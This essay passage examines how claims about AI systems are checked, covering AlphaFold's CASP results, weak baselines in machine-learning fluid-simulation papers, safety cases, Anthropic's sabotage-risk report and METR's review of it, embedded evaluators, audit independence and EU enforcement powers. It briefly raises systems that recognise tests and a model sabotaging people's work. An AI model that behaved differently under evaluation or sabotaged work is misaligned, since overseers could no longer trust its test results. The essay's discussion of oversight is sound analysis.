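In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92, far ahead of its rivals. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, also gave it a protein whose shape his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction, his team could interpret its old X-ray data within half an hour. The assessors did not need to see inside AlphaFold, because its developers could not have trained it on answers that nobody had. But the contest did not test AlphaFold on altered binding sites like those that AlphaFold 3 later got wrong.

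### Weak baselines

Researchers who propose a new method usually choose what to compare it with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024), Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim examined papers on networks that solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning a conventional method that was slower than it needed to be.

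Suppose, for example, that a network solves a two-dimensional flow in one second with an error of 1%, while a conventional program takes 1,000 seconds with an error of 0.01%. A paper might report that the network is 1,000 times faster. If the program's method is second-order, however, making the grid cells ten times wider raises its error a hundredfold, to 1%. The program then uses a tenth as many cells in each direction and a tenth as many time steps, so its running time falls by a factor of $10^3$, to one second, and the network has no advantage at equal accuracy.

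McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing learned models with an efficient conventional method, at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also found signs that researchers often leave unfavourable results unpublished. None of this requires dishonesty, since someone who knows neural networks well may not know the fastest conventional solver. But the field could easily have looked healthy by Durán's indicators, because it had good scores, ideas from physics and a growing number of publications. The developers of weather networks faced a harder comparison, because meteorologists already agreed that HRES was the forecast to beat.

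### Developers' reports and safety cases

A contest like CASP cannot test the safety of an advanced AI system, because nobody has a hidden set of right answers about how the system will behave once millions of people use it. The public depends heavily on what developers report about their own models. Developers have the best access to these models but are the least independent judges of them, so their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. For example, Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that its newest models' behaviour in real use was harder to predict. But outsiders usually cannot tell how many tests a company ran without reporting them.

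A safety case is a more demanding kind of report. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators required them of offshore oil companies after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer might make:

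- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- control measures would prevent it from doing so;
- it could cause one but can be trusted not to;
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The first and third arguments depend largely on tests of ability and behaviour, so they are weak if the system may recognise the tests. Writing the argument out lets a critic point to the step that assumes the system does not recognise them.

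A safety case is only as good as the effort to find fault with it, and appointing a formally independent reviewer does not guarantee that effort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, had reviewed it as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that BAE Systems had left many of the hazards unresolved, that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

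Reviews in AI have sometimes been more critical. In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work. METR published a review that accepted the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Readers could see where METR disagreed, though Anthropic had decided what to submit for review.

### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

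In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine training runs and internal incidents that a test before release would miss. METR says it needs this kind of access. The evaluators' independence would depend on who pays and can dismiss them, and their value to the public would depend on whether they may publish criticism without the company's consent.

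How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect whether they report truthfully, according to an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Evaluating an AI system is more complicated than measuring smoke, so its auditors would probably have more room to favor a client.

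Later in September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An external auditor would go beyond self-assessment. But the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require companies to act on an auditor's findings.

Illinois law requires audits starting in 2028. Until then, the law provides no evidence about any particular model. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did, regulators could have someone repeat a sample of the tests.

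The European Union has had stronger powers since August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, this gives the Commission both independence and access. Publication is less certain, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. If the Commission has published nothing about a model, the model may have passed an evaluation, failed one or never had one.
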